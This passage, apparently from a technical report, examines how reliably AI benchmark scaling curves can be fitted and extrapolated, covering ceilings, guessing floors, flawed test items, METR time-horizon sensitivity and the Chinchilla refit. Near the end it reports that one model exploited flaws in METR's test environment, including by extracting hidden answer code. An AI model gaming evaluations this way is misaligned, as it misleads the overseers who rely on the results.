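Information criteria correct for this with a penalty for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

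BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

where n is the number of models, RSS the sum of squared residuals and k the number of parameters. The curve with the lowest value wins. With ten models, adding a free ceiling to a logit line has to reduce the RSS by about 21% to pay for itself, and a six-parameter broken law has to reduce it by 60%. The Akaike criterion, in its version for small samples, asks for 45% and more than 99%. Two respectable criteria can thus disagree completely about the broken law. With eight models, the small-sample formula divides by zero and gives no answer at all.

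The criteria also help little when two curves have the same number of parameters. A straight line fitted to the score and one fitted to its logit, both against log compute, receive the same penalty, so the comparison depends only on the residuals. The analyst must first put both sets of residuals on the same scale, because one is in points and the other in logits.

Cross-validation tests prediction directly. The analyst leaves out one model, fits the curve to the others, predicts the missing score and repeats this for every model. Most of these predictions are interpolations. In the earlier ten-model example, the only upward extrapolation is the prediction for the largest model, and one result is not enough to tell a wrong curve from an unusual model. The analyst also needs to leave out variants of the same base model together, because the scores of any that remain would be too similar to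 the missing score for a fair test.

*Practical Scaling Laws* compares curves with a bootstrap. It draws a random sample from the training data with replacement, fits both forms to it, records which has the lower error and repeats this 200 times. How often each form has the lower error shows whether the result depends on a few data points. But resampling cannot produce a model larger than those already in the data.

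*Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) compares three curve forms on data from diffusion models, which generate images. One form, derived from theory, had the lowest BIC on all four datasets. It also had the smallest prediction error on three of the four when the researchers withheld the largest model size, but on only two when they withheld the larger training sets instead. BIC was therefore a useful guide to which curve would extrapolate best, but a much less decisive one than its result on all four datasets suggested.

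Sometimes the data do not show which curve fits better. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits both a sigmoid and a straight line in log compute to scores during reinforcement learning and reports that both describe the observed range well. Their forecasts must still diverge at large enough compute, because only the sigmoid has a ceiling.

Curves for loss have the same problem. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares a single power law with one that adds a second power-law term. The loss floor is 1.042 in the single law and 0.106 in the other. The single law misses systematically at both ends of the compute range, which is a sound reason to reject it but doesn't show that the second curve has the right floor.

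With few data points, these methods can reject a curve that has the wrong shape within the range of the data or far too many parameters, but they can't reveal a ceiling that no model has come near or a break in the trend beyond the largest model.

### Two curves tested up to 6.7 times further

Krajewski and colleagues tested their two-parameter power law against a broken power law with one break. They trained a series of models with one architecture, one data mixture and about 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted both curves to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. They list ten of these larger runs, three of them at the largest budget.

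The predictions were off by an average of 2.0 points with the power law and 2.5 with the broken law across twelve benchmarks. Each law was more accurate on six of them. The errors were largest on GSM8K, at 5.6 points for the power law and 8.1 for the broken law. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, the power law was off by 1.9 points and the broken law by 5.6. The broken law was more accurate on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, with an error of 0.4 points compared with 2.6 for the power law.

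The two curves were fitted to slightly different data. For the power law, the researchers dropped runs that scored less than 5 points above random guessing, because their noisy scores disturbed the fit. For the broken law, they kept nearly everything above the guessing level, which helped locate the lower end of the curve. Part of the difference in errors may come from this choice rather than from the formulas.

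In a second comparison, whose averages are somewhat lower, the broken law fitted the training runs better, with a typical residual of 0.7 points against 1.1, but predicted the larger runs slightly worse, with an average error of 2.0 points against 1.5. Two other methods in this comparison first predict a loss-like quantity from compute, then convert it to a score with a straight line or a sigmoid. Their average errors were 4.4 and 4.7 points respectively. Krajewski and colleagues attribute these larger errors to compounding over the two steps. They also state that the two-step methods often fitted the training runs better, but the averages in their table show the opposite.

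Accurate predictions at this distance are weak evidence that a curve will be accurate further out. In the held-out test on ARC-Challenge, a harder version of ARC-Easy, the broken law and the power law were both accurate to within 2 points. But when the researchers fitted the broken law to all their runs, its limit for that benchmark was 59%, whereas the power law assumes that the score eventually reaches 100%. For GSM8K, the broken law's limit was an impossible 152%. With the published coefficients, the curve passes 100% at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, only five times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

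A factor of 6.7 is 0.83 of an order of magnitude. In the 30% and 45% example, curves with very different ceilings were still within 4 points of each other at a full order of magnitude, so this test could hardly have distinguished them. It does support short extrapolations within a fixed training recipe, using either of the two forms. Krajewski and colleagues list the lack of calibrated prediction intervals among the limitations of their work.

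### Why a reinforcement-learning study chose a free ceiling

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* had better data for estimating a ceiling. Its researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours, far enough for the score to level off. Every 100 training steps they measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They used the curve

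R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the pass rate, R₀ its starting value, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B the steepness. This is a sigmoid in log compute with a free ceiling and a floor at R₀.

The alternative was a power law, R = A − D/C^B, whose ceiling, A, is also estimated from the data. When the researchers fitted it to the run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 100%, and when they started the fit at 5,000 hours, it gave 74%. The sigmoid gave 64.5% both times, and the actual curve levelled off near 65%. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to high compute alone, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours, and by then a long run has already used most of its compute.

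The two forms nearly match at high compute because the sigmoid is approximately A − D/C^B when C is much larger than C_mid. They differ at low compute. As C decreases, the power law falls without limit, while the sigmoid levels off at R₀. Fitting a power law to early points therefore changes its shape and distorts its estimate of the ceiling, A.

The study also dropped the earliest part of training, usually the first 1,500 GPU-hours, or about one pass through the training problems. The pass rate rises quickly and almost linearly in this period, before the sigmoid pattern begins. The researchers describe the cut-off as a heuristic. An earlier cut-off often added noise, and a later one would have left too few points, since even the largest fit had only about 75. For the 100,000-hour run, the choice made little difference. Including the early points left the ceiling at 64.5%, and fitting all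 100,000 hours moved it to 65.5%. In less stable runs, the early phase can plateau or depart from the sigmoid, so the result depends more on where the fit begins.

The comparison with the power law was not entirely even. The fitting procedure searched for the sigmoid's ceiling only between 45% and 80%, so it could not have returned 100%, the value that counted against the power law. However, the estimated ceiling of 64.5% is well inside that range, and three independent runs of a shorter version of the procedure gave ceilings within 1.5 points of one another.

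The study is a limited guide to forecasting frontier models. Its 75 points all come from one model during training, so they contain none of the scatter between separately trained models, and the forecast test went only from 50,000 to 100,000 hours, a factor of two. The curve was also very steep. With B at 1.70, the logit of the share of the total gain rises by 3.9 for each tenfold increase in compute, about five times the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated across published models. A single long run can therefore cover most of the S, including the part near the ceiling. On a benchmark where scores rise as slowly as in their data, covering the same part of the curve would take roughly five times as many orders of magnitude of compute.

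### Tasks that do not follow the smooth curve

All these curves assume that there is a regular trend to extrapolate. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often this is true. They went back to the data of an earlier study with 46 tasks and checked each one against the form

S = a × e^(c × L) + b

where L is the model's loss on a validation text. If the form holds, the score is a straight line in e^(c × L). Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved in this smooth and predictable way. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five groups: scores that got worse with scale, scores that changed direction, scores that improved but with a lot of noise, scores without any trend, and "breakthroughs", in which models stayed near the bottom for a long time and then improved abruptly.

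The 39% is the share of tasks that fit one formula, and some of the others might be predictable with a different one. Breakthroughs, for example, can follow a sigmoid, although Lourie and colleagues note that it is hard to extrapolate from its flat early part. Other tasks may show a trend only when a wider range of models is tested. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was clearer in the first study, which covered a wider range.

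The trend also depended on seemingly minor details, such as which text the researchers used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web-based collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, both sets of models followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on programming code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, the same switch reversed which training data looked better.

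They then compared ten tasks that appear in both studies and found different trends in three. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. The studies used different model architectures and question formats, and the first offered fewer answer choices on CommonsenseQA. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, scores rose with scale in both studies, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed.

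Lourie and colleagues relate scores to loss, not directly to training compute, so the percentage they report does not carry over to curves of score against compute. Their sensitivity to the choice of validation text does not directly carry over either, because compute does not depend on the text used to measure loss. Reversals and missing trends do carry over within a single training recipe, where more compute normally means lower loss. A score that falls and then rises as loss improves will do the same as compute grows. Question format and answer choices are properties of the test and can alter either kind of curve.

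The researchers limit their finding to downstream scaling laws "under current practice". Training neural networks was also notoriously unreliable until methods improved, and they expect that better ways of measuring and fitting could make these scaling laws reliable too. They also relied on existing data from two projects, which may share biases they did not detect. For now, they advise others to plot the data and check the residuals for their own task and setup before relying on a scaling law.

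## Ceilings, guessing floors and tests that run out of hard questions

A sigmoid flattens at both ends, so an analyst who fits one needs to know the score that guessing earns and the highest score achievable in practice. Many analysts assume these are 0 and 100%. Either value can be wrong, and analysts often can't determine the right ones from the scores.

### The guessing floor

On a multiple-choice test with k options per question, random guessing earns g = 1/k on average, or 25% with four options. If a model knows the answers to a share q of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is S = g + (1 − g) × q. Analysts correct for guessing by solving for q:

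q = (S − g) / (1 − g)

A score of 40% on a four-option test therefore corresponds to a q of 20%.

Without a correction for guessing, the fitted curve is too flat. Suppose two models score 28.75% and 40% on a four-option test, and the second used ten times as much compute as the first. If scores are rescaled so that guessing gives 0% and a perfect score gives 100%, the rescaled scores, q, are 5% and 20%. A straight line through the logits of the raw scores rises by 0.5 per tenfold increase in compute and predicts 52% for a model with ten times the compute of the second. A line through the logits of q rises by 1.56 and predicts a raw score of 66%. After another tenfold increase, the two forecasts are 65% and 89%.

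The corrected scores are very noisy close to the floor. On a 1,000-question test with four options, a score of 27% has a standard error of 1.4 points. This gives a q of 2.7% with a standard error of 1.9 points, so the logit ranges from −4.8 to −3.0 within one standard error. A model that often picks plausible wrong answers can also score below the floor, which makes q negative and its logit undefined. The formula also assumes blind guessing. If a model can rule out two of the four options, it gets half of its guesses right, and the formula counts this partial knowledge as a smaller number of fully known answers.

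Tests with open answers have almost no guessing floor. In FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, a model must submit a short program that returns the answer, which is often an integer. A blind guess would almost never be right.

### Flawed questions and the practical ceiling

If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer gets no credit. When a share f of the questions has flaws that no correct answer can get past, the practical ceiling A is 1 − f. With a floor and a ceiling, the sigmoid becomes

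S = g + (A − g) / (1 + e^(−b(x − m)))

where b is the steepness per tenfold increase in compute, and m is the log compute x at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling.

The share of flawed questions can be large even on carefully made tests. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but in May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version released in June corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%. In Tier 4, the hardest part, 12 of the 50 problems were corrected and 7 removed. If none of these 19 had been answerable, the old Tier 4 would have had a ceiling of 62%. The actual ceiling was probably higher, because a correct answer may still have counted on some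 of the flawed problems.

If errors are spread evenly over easy and hard questions, they lower all scores by about the same factor and hardly change the order of the models. Consistent with this, Backlist's news digest *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

Errors in the hardest questions lower the scores of only those models that could have solved them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an earlier repair of two problems, in January 2026. On one, the grader had failed to credit correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. The other had a faulty problem statement, and Epoch re-ran it only for models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Each problem is worth about 2 points, so the repair could raise the strongest models' scores by up to about 4 points, but it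 didn't change the weakest models' scores. A curve fitted to the scores from before the repair would have been slightly too flat at the top.

SWE-bench Verified has a similar problem. Its 500 tasks come from open-source Python projects. In each one, a model has to fix a reported issue with code that passes tests the model can't see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. Some tests were too strict. In one case, they imported a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a working solution that used a different name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.

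If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, which looks like a slowdown if the ceiling is 100%. To measure progress below a ceiling A, an analyst can use ln(S/(A − S)), which is the ordinary logit when A is 100%:

| Assumed ceiling | Value at 74.9% | Value at 80.9% | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
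| 100% | 1.09 | 1.44 | 0.35 |
| 89.8% | 1.61 | 2.21 | 0.59 |
| 83.6% | 2.15 | 3.40 | 1.25 |

With the lowest ceiling, the same 6 points represent more than three times as much progress as with a ceiling of 100%.

The middle row allows for models that pass flawed tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning included details from the project's release notes that helped it guess an unstated requirement. If all 31 are among the 82 flawed tasks, the ceiling for that model is 89.8%. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, a sign that it had seen them in training. The ceiling therefore depends partly on what a model has memorized, and it can rise between generations even if programming ability doesn't improve.

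OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. An automated pipeline found 200 broken tasks among the 731 in the public set, and human reviewers found 249. If models couldn't pass broken tasks, the highest possible score would be 73% by the pipeline's count or 66% by the reviewers', but the best model had already scored 80.3%. Even if that model passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 tasks that the pipeline flagged as broken, or 105 by the reviewers' count.

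The share of broken tasks is only a rough guide to the ceiling, partly because some flaws make a task easier. For 9.4% of all tasks, human reviewers most often chose incomplete tests as the main problem, and such tests can let a partial fix pass. The 83.6% for SWE-bench Verified is therefore also rough. An analyst is better off trying several plausible ceilings than relying on one.

### Why low scores do not reveal the ceiling

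Without an audit, the analyst has to estimate the ceiling from the scores. While scores are low, this is practically impossible. Take a test without a guessing floor:

S = A / (1 + e^(−b(x − m)))

If x is well below m, the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the formula is approximately

S ≈ A × e^(b(x − m)) = (A × e^(−bm)) × e^(bx)

The growth rate of the scores then determines b, and their overall level determines the product A × e^(−bm), but not A and m separately. If the ceiling is 60% instead of 100%, lowering m by 0.511/b leaves the product unchanged, because ln(0.6) is −0.511. With b = 1.5, m drops from 27 to 26.66.

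These two curves predict the following scores:

| Training compute (FLOP) | A = 100%, m = 27 | A = 60%, m = 26.66 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.1% | 1.1% | less than 0.01 |
| 10²⁵ | 4.7% | 4.6% | 0.15 |
| 10²⁶ | 18.2% | 16.3% | 2.0 |
| 10²⁷ | 50.0% | 37.5% | 12.5 |
| 10²⁸ | 81.8% | 52.9% | 28.8 |

An analyst whose largest model used 10²⁵ FLOP has no way to choose between forecasts of 82% and 53% for 10²⁸. The test would need about 80,000 questions to make the difference between the curves at 10²⁵ twice the sampling error of one model's score. At 10²⁶ about 1,400 questions would be enough, but scatter between models obscures the difference, because half a logit of scatter moves a score of 18% by about 7 points and the curves are only 2 points apart.

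The same problem arises when the curve describes progress over time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it does not fit a logistic curve to the growth of time horizons because that growth has shown no sign of slowing. With data from only the left side of such a curve, small differences in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes".

The upper level of a curve is just as uncertain when the easy questions are missing. METR plots success against task length, so the curve approaches its ceiling for short tasks. A reader commenting on *How to game the METR plot* describes fitting a sigmoid with a free top and bottom to models' average success rates. For short tasks, the curve levelled off slightly above 100% when all tasks were included, but at 70% without the set that contains the shortest ones. The fit was quick and the reader had not fully checked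 the code, but we would expect this result when few data points lie near the ceiling.

### Why scores near the ceiling say little about ability

The ceiling is much easier to estimate once several models' scores have levelled off at the same value. But those scores are a poor measure of how capable the models are or how quickly they are improving.

For a score S on a test of n questions, the sampling error of the logit is approximately 1/√(n × S × (1 − S)). The corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath has 43 problems, two of which are public, and Epoch normally uses the other 41 for scoring. If a model solves about half of the 41, the sampling error is 0.3 logits. If it solves 40, it scores 97.6% and the error is 1.0. In the middle of the range, one more correct answer raises the logit by 0.10, but going from 39 correct answers to 40 raises it by 0.72. A 41st makes the logit infinite. At a score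 of 97.6%, reducing the error to 0.3 would take a test of about 430 problems.

When a model answers 40 of 41 questions correctly, even the standard error is misleading, because the uncertainty is lopsided. An exact 90% interval for the model's true success rate runs from 89% to 99.9%, or from 2.1 to 6.7 logits. With b = 1.5 and a ceiling of 100%, this interval covers three orders of magnitude of compute, so 40 correct answers would be plausible for either of two models whose compute differs a thousandfold.

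The one failure might also be due to an error in the test. If one of the 41 answer keys is wrong, the ceiling is 97.6% and the model has reached it.

Very high reliability is hard to measure for the same reasons. In a note on the limits of its method, METR estimates that measuring a model's 99% horizon, the length of task it completes 99% of the time, would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks capped success at 98%, every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

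### Saturated tests and new questions

A perfect score is what statisticians call a censored measurement, meaning that only a limit is known. If a model solves all 41 problems on a test, its true logit could be anything above about 2.6, at 95% confidence. Fitting the curve to the numbers of correct and incorrect answers handles this correctly, because a perfect score then counts as evidence for high ability without favouring any particular value. Replacing 100% with 99% to get a finite logit gives every model at the top the same ability and flattens the trend.

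Dropping such models from the fit also causes bias. Suppose the curve rises by one logit per tenfold increase in compute, individual models scatter around it by half a logit, and the largest models average 95%. If the analyst discards every score above 95%, the remaining half of these models average 0.4 logits below the true curve. The last tenfold increase in compute then appears to raise scores by only about 0.6 logits.

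If an analyst drops a whole test once the best models score near its maximum, the remaining tests are disproportionately those on which progress has been slow. Averaging whichever tests are in use at the time makes this worse, because the newest models' averages include only hard tests. Combined capability scales are meant to avoid this by estimating each test's difficulty.

Adding new hard questions can bias the trend the other way. Suppose two models each have an even chance of solving any question in a pool. A developer gives the first model one try at each question and builds a test from those it got wrong. The first model scores 0% on the new test by construction, while the second scores about 50%. A curve through these scores would show rapid progress even though the models are equally capable.

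Real task selection is less extreme. According to the same METR note, developers mostly create tasks that current models can't do but might manage in one or two years. Scores on such tests start low and should rise quickly if the developers guessed right. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which reflects that choice of tasks more than how fast models improve at programming in general.

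In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks in its suite that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat (METR, 2026). It then re-estimated 14 models on the new suite. METR considers the new suite an improvement but acknowledges that the change slightly alters what it estimates. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, says that METR now estimates much faster progress. An analyst who plots old and new estimates together would count part of this change as progress by the models.

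### How much METR's estimates depend on the analysis

In March 2026, METR published a detailed check of how much its results depend on the method of analysis. The check shows what happens to an estimate when a model nears the limit of what a test can measure. It doesn't test curves of score against training compute, because its horizontal axis is the time a task takes a person.

As METR explains in that analysis, the suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. They range from one second to over 20 hours, and none takes longer than 30. Each model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a separate curve for each model:

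P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. The 80% horizon, the task length at which P is 80%, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest 50% horizon, had an h of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. These figures imply a β of about 0.6.

Most tasks in the suite are shorter than 12 hours, so the point where the curve crosses 50% depends heavily on its slope at shorter lengths. A flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR found that a penalty term in its fitting code made all curves slightly too flat. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

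Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. The logistic curve assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, but models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute. A steep curve gives such failures almost no chance of happening, so each one counts heavily against it. The fitting procedure therefore chooses a flatter curve, which changes the estimates for tasks hundreds of times longer. To measure this effect, METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this could only improve Opus 4.6's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

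METR then tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the curve. One gave all models the same slope. Another capped success at 99.5% to allow for occasional lapses. Others used curves that approach their limits more slowly, minimized squared errors instead of maximizing the likelihood, or used no formula, for example by averaging the success rates of tasks of similar length. Across the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The variation was generally smaller for other models, whose horizons were further from the length of the suite's longest tasks.

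METR compared the methods by cross-validation, leaving out one task family at a time. The logistic curve with one slope for all models did best on both measures of error. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently added more noise than information. Several other curves, including the one METR actually uses, did almost as well. This test only covers existing tasks, so it can't show which curve is right beyond 30 hours.

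The choice of tasks mattered more than most changes of curve. Leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few public tasks in machine-learning research. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of its attempts, while the previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in 0–50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate.

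The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of single human completion times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks without a usable human time, METR uses a researcher's estimate, and 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are more likely to be too high than too low, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR estimated the effect by adding extra noise to the lengths, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. It stresses that this correction is very uncertain.

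The next table shows how the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 changes. The figure for a common slope is worked back from METR's noise-corrected value for it.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's usual method | 12 h |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 h |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
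| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

METR concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimate inside its confidence intervals, which it calls very wide. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, and every estimate in the table falls within it. But the alternatives are all lower than the usual estimate of 12 hours, which may well be too high. The upper end of the interval is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so no data can confirm or exclude it.

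The interval comes from a bootstrap over task families, tasks and attempts, so it includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which METR considers the main source. It assumes that the shape of the curve and the recorded task lengths are correct, so the sensitivity analysis covers errors that the interval leaves out.

If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 1.5 equals a little over two months of progress. That hardly changes a trend over several years, but it is a large error when comparing two new models or forecasting the next one. On a plot of horizons against training compute, the newest model would often also be the largest, so it would have high leverage on the fitted curve, and most of its error would carry over into the forecast.

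Later models have gone beyond what the suite can measure. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its public tracker that values above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The model had exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting such exploits as successes on long tasks raises the estimated horizon, as a real improvement would.

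METR released a new version of its task suite in November 2026. The new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Adding tasks that current models still fail means the test can measure stronger models again. But it is expensive to have people complete long tasks, and most of the longer tasks in the earlier suite had no human completion times. METR's account of the new results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

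## Different parameter values that fit the same data almost equally well

Within one curve family, quite different parameter values can fit the same data about equally well and still give very different forecasts for larger models. Most of the evidence concerns loss, because one team can train hundreds of small models and record the loss of each, whereas benchmark scores for large models are scarce.

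### Fitting the loss law

The most widely used law for loss has separate terms for model size and training data:

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and E is the loss floor. A, B, α and β determine how large the other two terms are and how quickly they shrink. DeepMind's Chinchilla study, by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), popularized this form, and its fitting procedure became standard.

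For each training run, the procedure takes the difference z between the logarithms of the predicted and the actual loss. The run then adds to the fitting error

z²/2 if |z| ≤ 0.001, and 0.001 × (|z| − 0.0005) otherwise

The fit uses the Huber function, which penalizes errors of more than about 0.1% in proportion to their size instead of their square, so a few odd runs can't dominate the result.

No formula gives the five best values, so an optimiser searches for them. It starts from a guess, changes the values in steps that reduce the fitting error, and stops when further steps barely reduce it. It can end up in a local minimum, where every small change makes the fit worse although a better fit exists elsewhere. Researchers therefore run it from every point on a grid of starting values (4,500 combinations in the original procedure) and keep the best result.

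The parameters also compensate for one another. A lower floor E with smaller exponents can produce nearly the same curve over the range of the data, but the predicted loss then keeps falling for longer beyond that range.

### The Chinchilla interval

The Chinchilla study trained over 400 models to find the best way to divide compute between model size and training data. Under the loss law, the best model size grows as C^a, where C is training compute and a = β/(α + β). If a is 0.5, model size and data should grow at the same rate. The study's fit gave an a of 0.454, with an interval from 0.454 to 0.455.

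Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that this interval was far too narrow. They reconstructed 245 of the runs from the positions and colours of the points in one of the study's figures, set aside five outliers and refitted the law. They then ran a bootstrap with 4,000 refits. They estimated a at 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, so an 80% interval would be about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times the published width. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would have required around 600,000 training runs.

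The cause was an optimiser that stopped too early, as the researchers behind the study confirmed. They had averaged the Huber values over the runs instead of adding them up. Both versions have the same minimum, but averaging over 400 runs makes every improvement 400 times smaller, small enough to trigger the stopping rule well before the minimum. This affected the main fit and every bootstrap refit. Since the parameters barely moved from their starting values, the refits all gave nearly the same answer, and the interval looked extremely precise.

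Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the law published in the paper worse. At 100 billion tokens, the rounding raises the data term by 13% and the predicted loss by about 0.04.

Sun and Xiao (2026) checked the correction with more exact data in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*. Their software read 115 runs directly from the drawing instructions in the figure's file, which ruled out imprecise tracing as the reason for the wide interval. Independent refits gave an interval about 0.045 wide around a central value of 0.50. When they started every bootstrap refit from the solution for the full data, the narrow interval reappeared.

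The starting point should hardly matter if the optimiser reaches the minimum. Besiroglu and colleagues also skipped the grid of starting points in their bootstrap, but their optimiser converged and their interval was wide. The two explanations for the narrow interval therefore probably describe the same fault, which is that the refits stayed close to where they began.

The next table shows how much the early stop affects forecasts by comparing the study's unrounded parameters with the refit, at 20 training tokens per parameter. The last column shows how many times more compute is needed to reach the loss in the third column under the refit than under the study's parameters.

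| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, original parameters | Loss, refit | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10¹⁸ (smallest runs) | 3.02 | 3.03 | 1.1 |
| 3 × 10²¹ (largest runs) | 2.20 | 2.22 | 1.2 |
| 3 × 10²² | 2.05 | 2.08 | 1.7 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.90 | 1.96 | 4.8 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 1.88 | 46 |

The two curves are less than 1% apart within the range of the data. Most of the gap at 10²⁶ comes from their different loss floors, 1.69 for the original parameters and 1.82 for the refit. The compute ratio grows so quickly because both curves are nearly flat by then, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large multiple of compute.

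The 240 runs together clearly favour the refit, but each run provides only weak evidence. Ten such runs would on average favour it by a factor of only about six.

The study's main recommendation still holds. Its two other methods, which do not fit the loss law, had already indicated that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. The refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla itself, whereas the faulty fit implied about 70.

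A central estimate can therefore be sound even when its stated precision is not. Here, though, the sound estimate came from the other two methods, since the faulty fit's value of 0.454 is more than three standard errors below the refit's. The refit's wider interval is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Equally good fits in four published series

Even an optimiser that works properly returns only one set of parameter values, though others may fit the data almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, asked how much the forecasts from these alternatives can differ. They call the existence of such alternatives the Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for different models that describe the same data about equally well.

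They used four series of training runs: one from Krajewski and colleagues, an open series called Delphi, and two whose data other researchers had read off figures in the Chinchilla and Llama 3 papers.

| Series | Runs in the fit | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 149 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ to 3.8 × 10²² |
| Delphi | 81 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ to 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla | 123 | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ |
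| Llama 3 | 133 | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² |

For each series, Mlodozeniec and Frei first fitted the five-parameter law in the standard way, from 3,125 starting points, and recorded the fitting error. They then searched among parameter values with an error no larger than that for the ones that predict the highest and the lowest loss at 300 times the largest training compute, again at 20 tokens per parameter.

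For the same loss, the resulting curves imply amounts of compute that differ by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the series. Each curve fits at least as well as the one the standard procedure returned, by the criterion that procedure uses.

Part of this range comes from poor optimisation. Mlodozeniec and Frei used a method that proves how low the fitting error can go, and found that the errors of the standard fits were between 2% and 180% above the minimum. When a fit has nearly three times the minimum error, many other curves fit the data at least as well. Using more starting points usually lowered the error and narrowed the range, but on the Llama 3 data, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

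Their version of the standard procedure also averages the Huber values and leaves the optimiser at its default settings, so the fault behind the Chinchilla interval may have widened these ranges too. But the search for the highest and lowest forecasts was local and could have missed more extreme curves. The figures of 14 and 146 are therefore rough and could be too high or too low.

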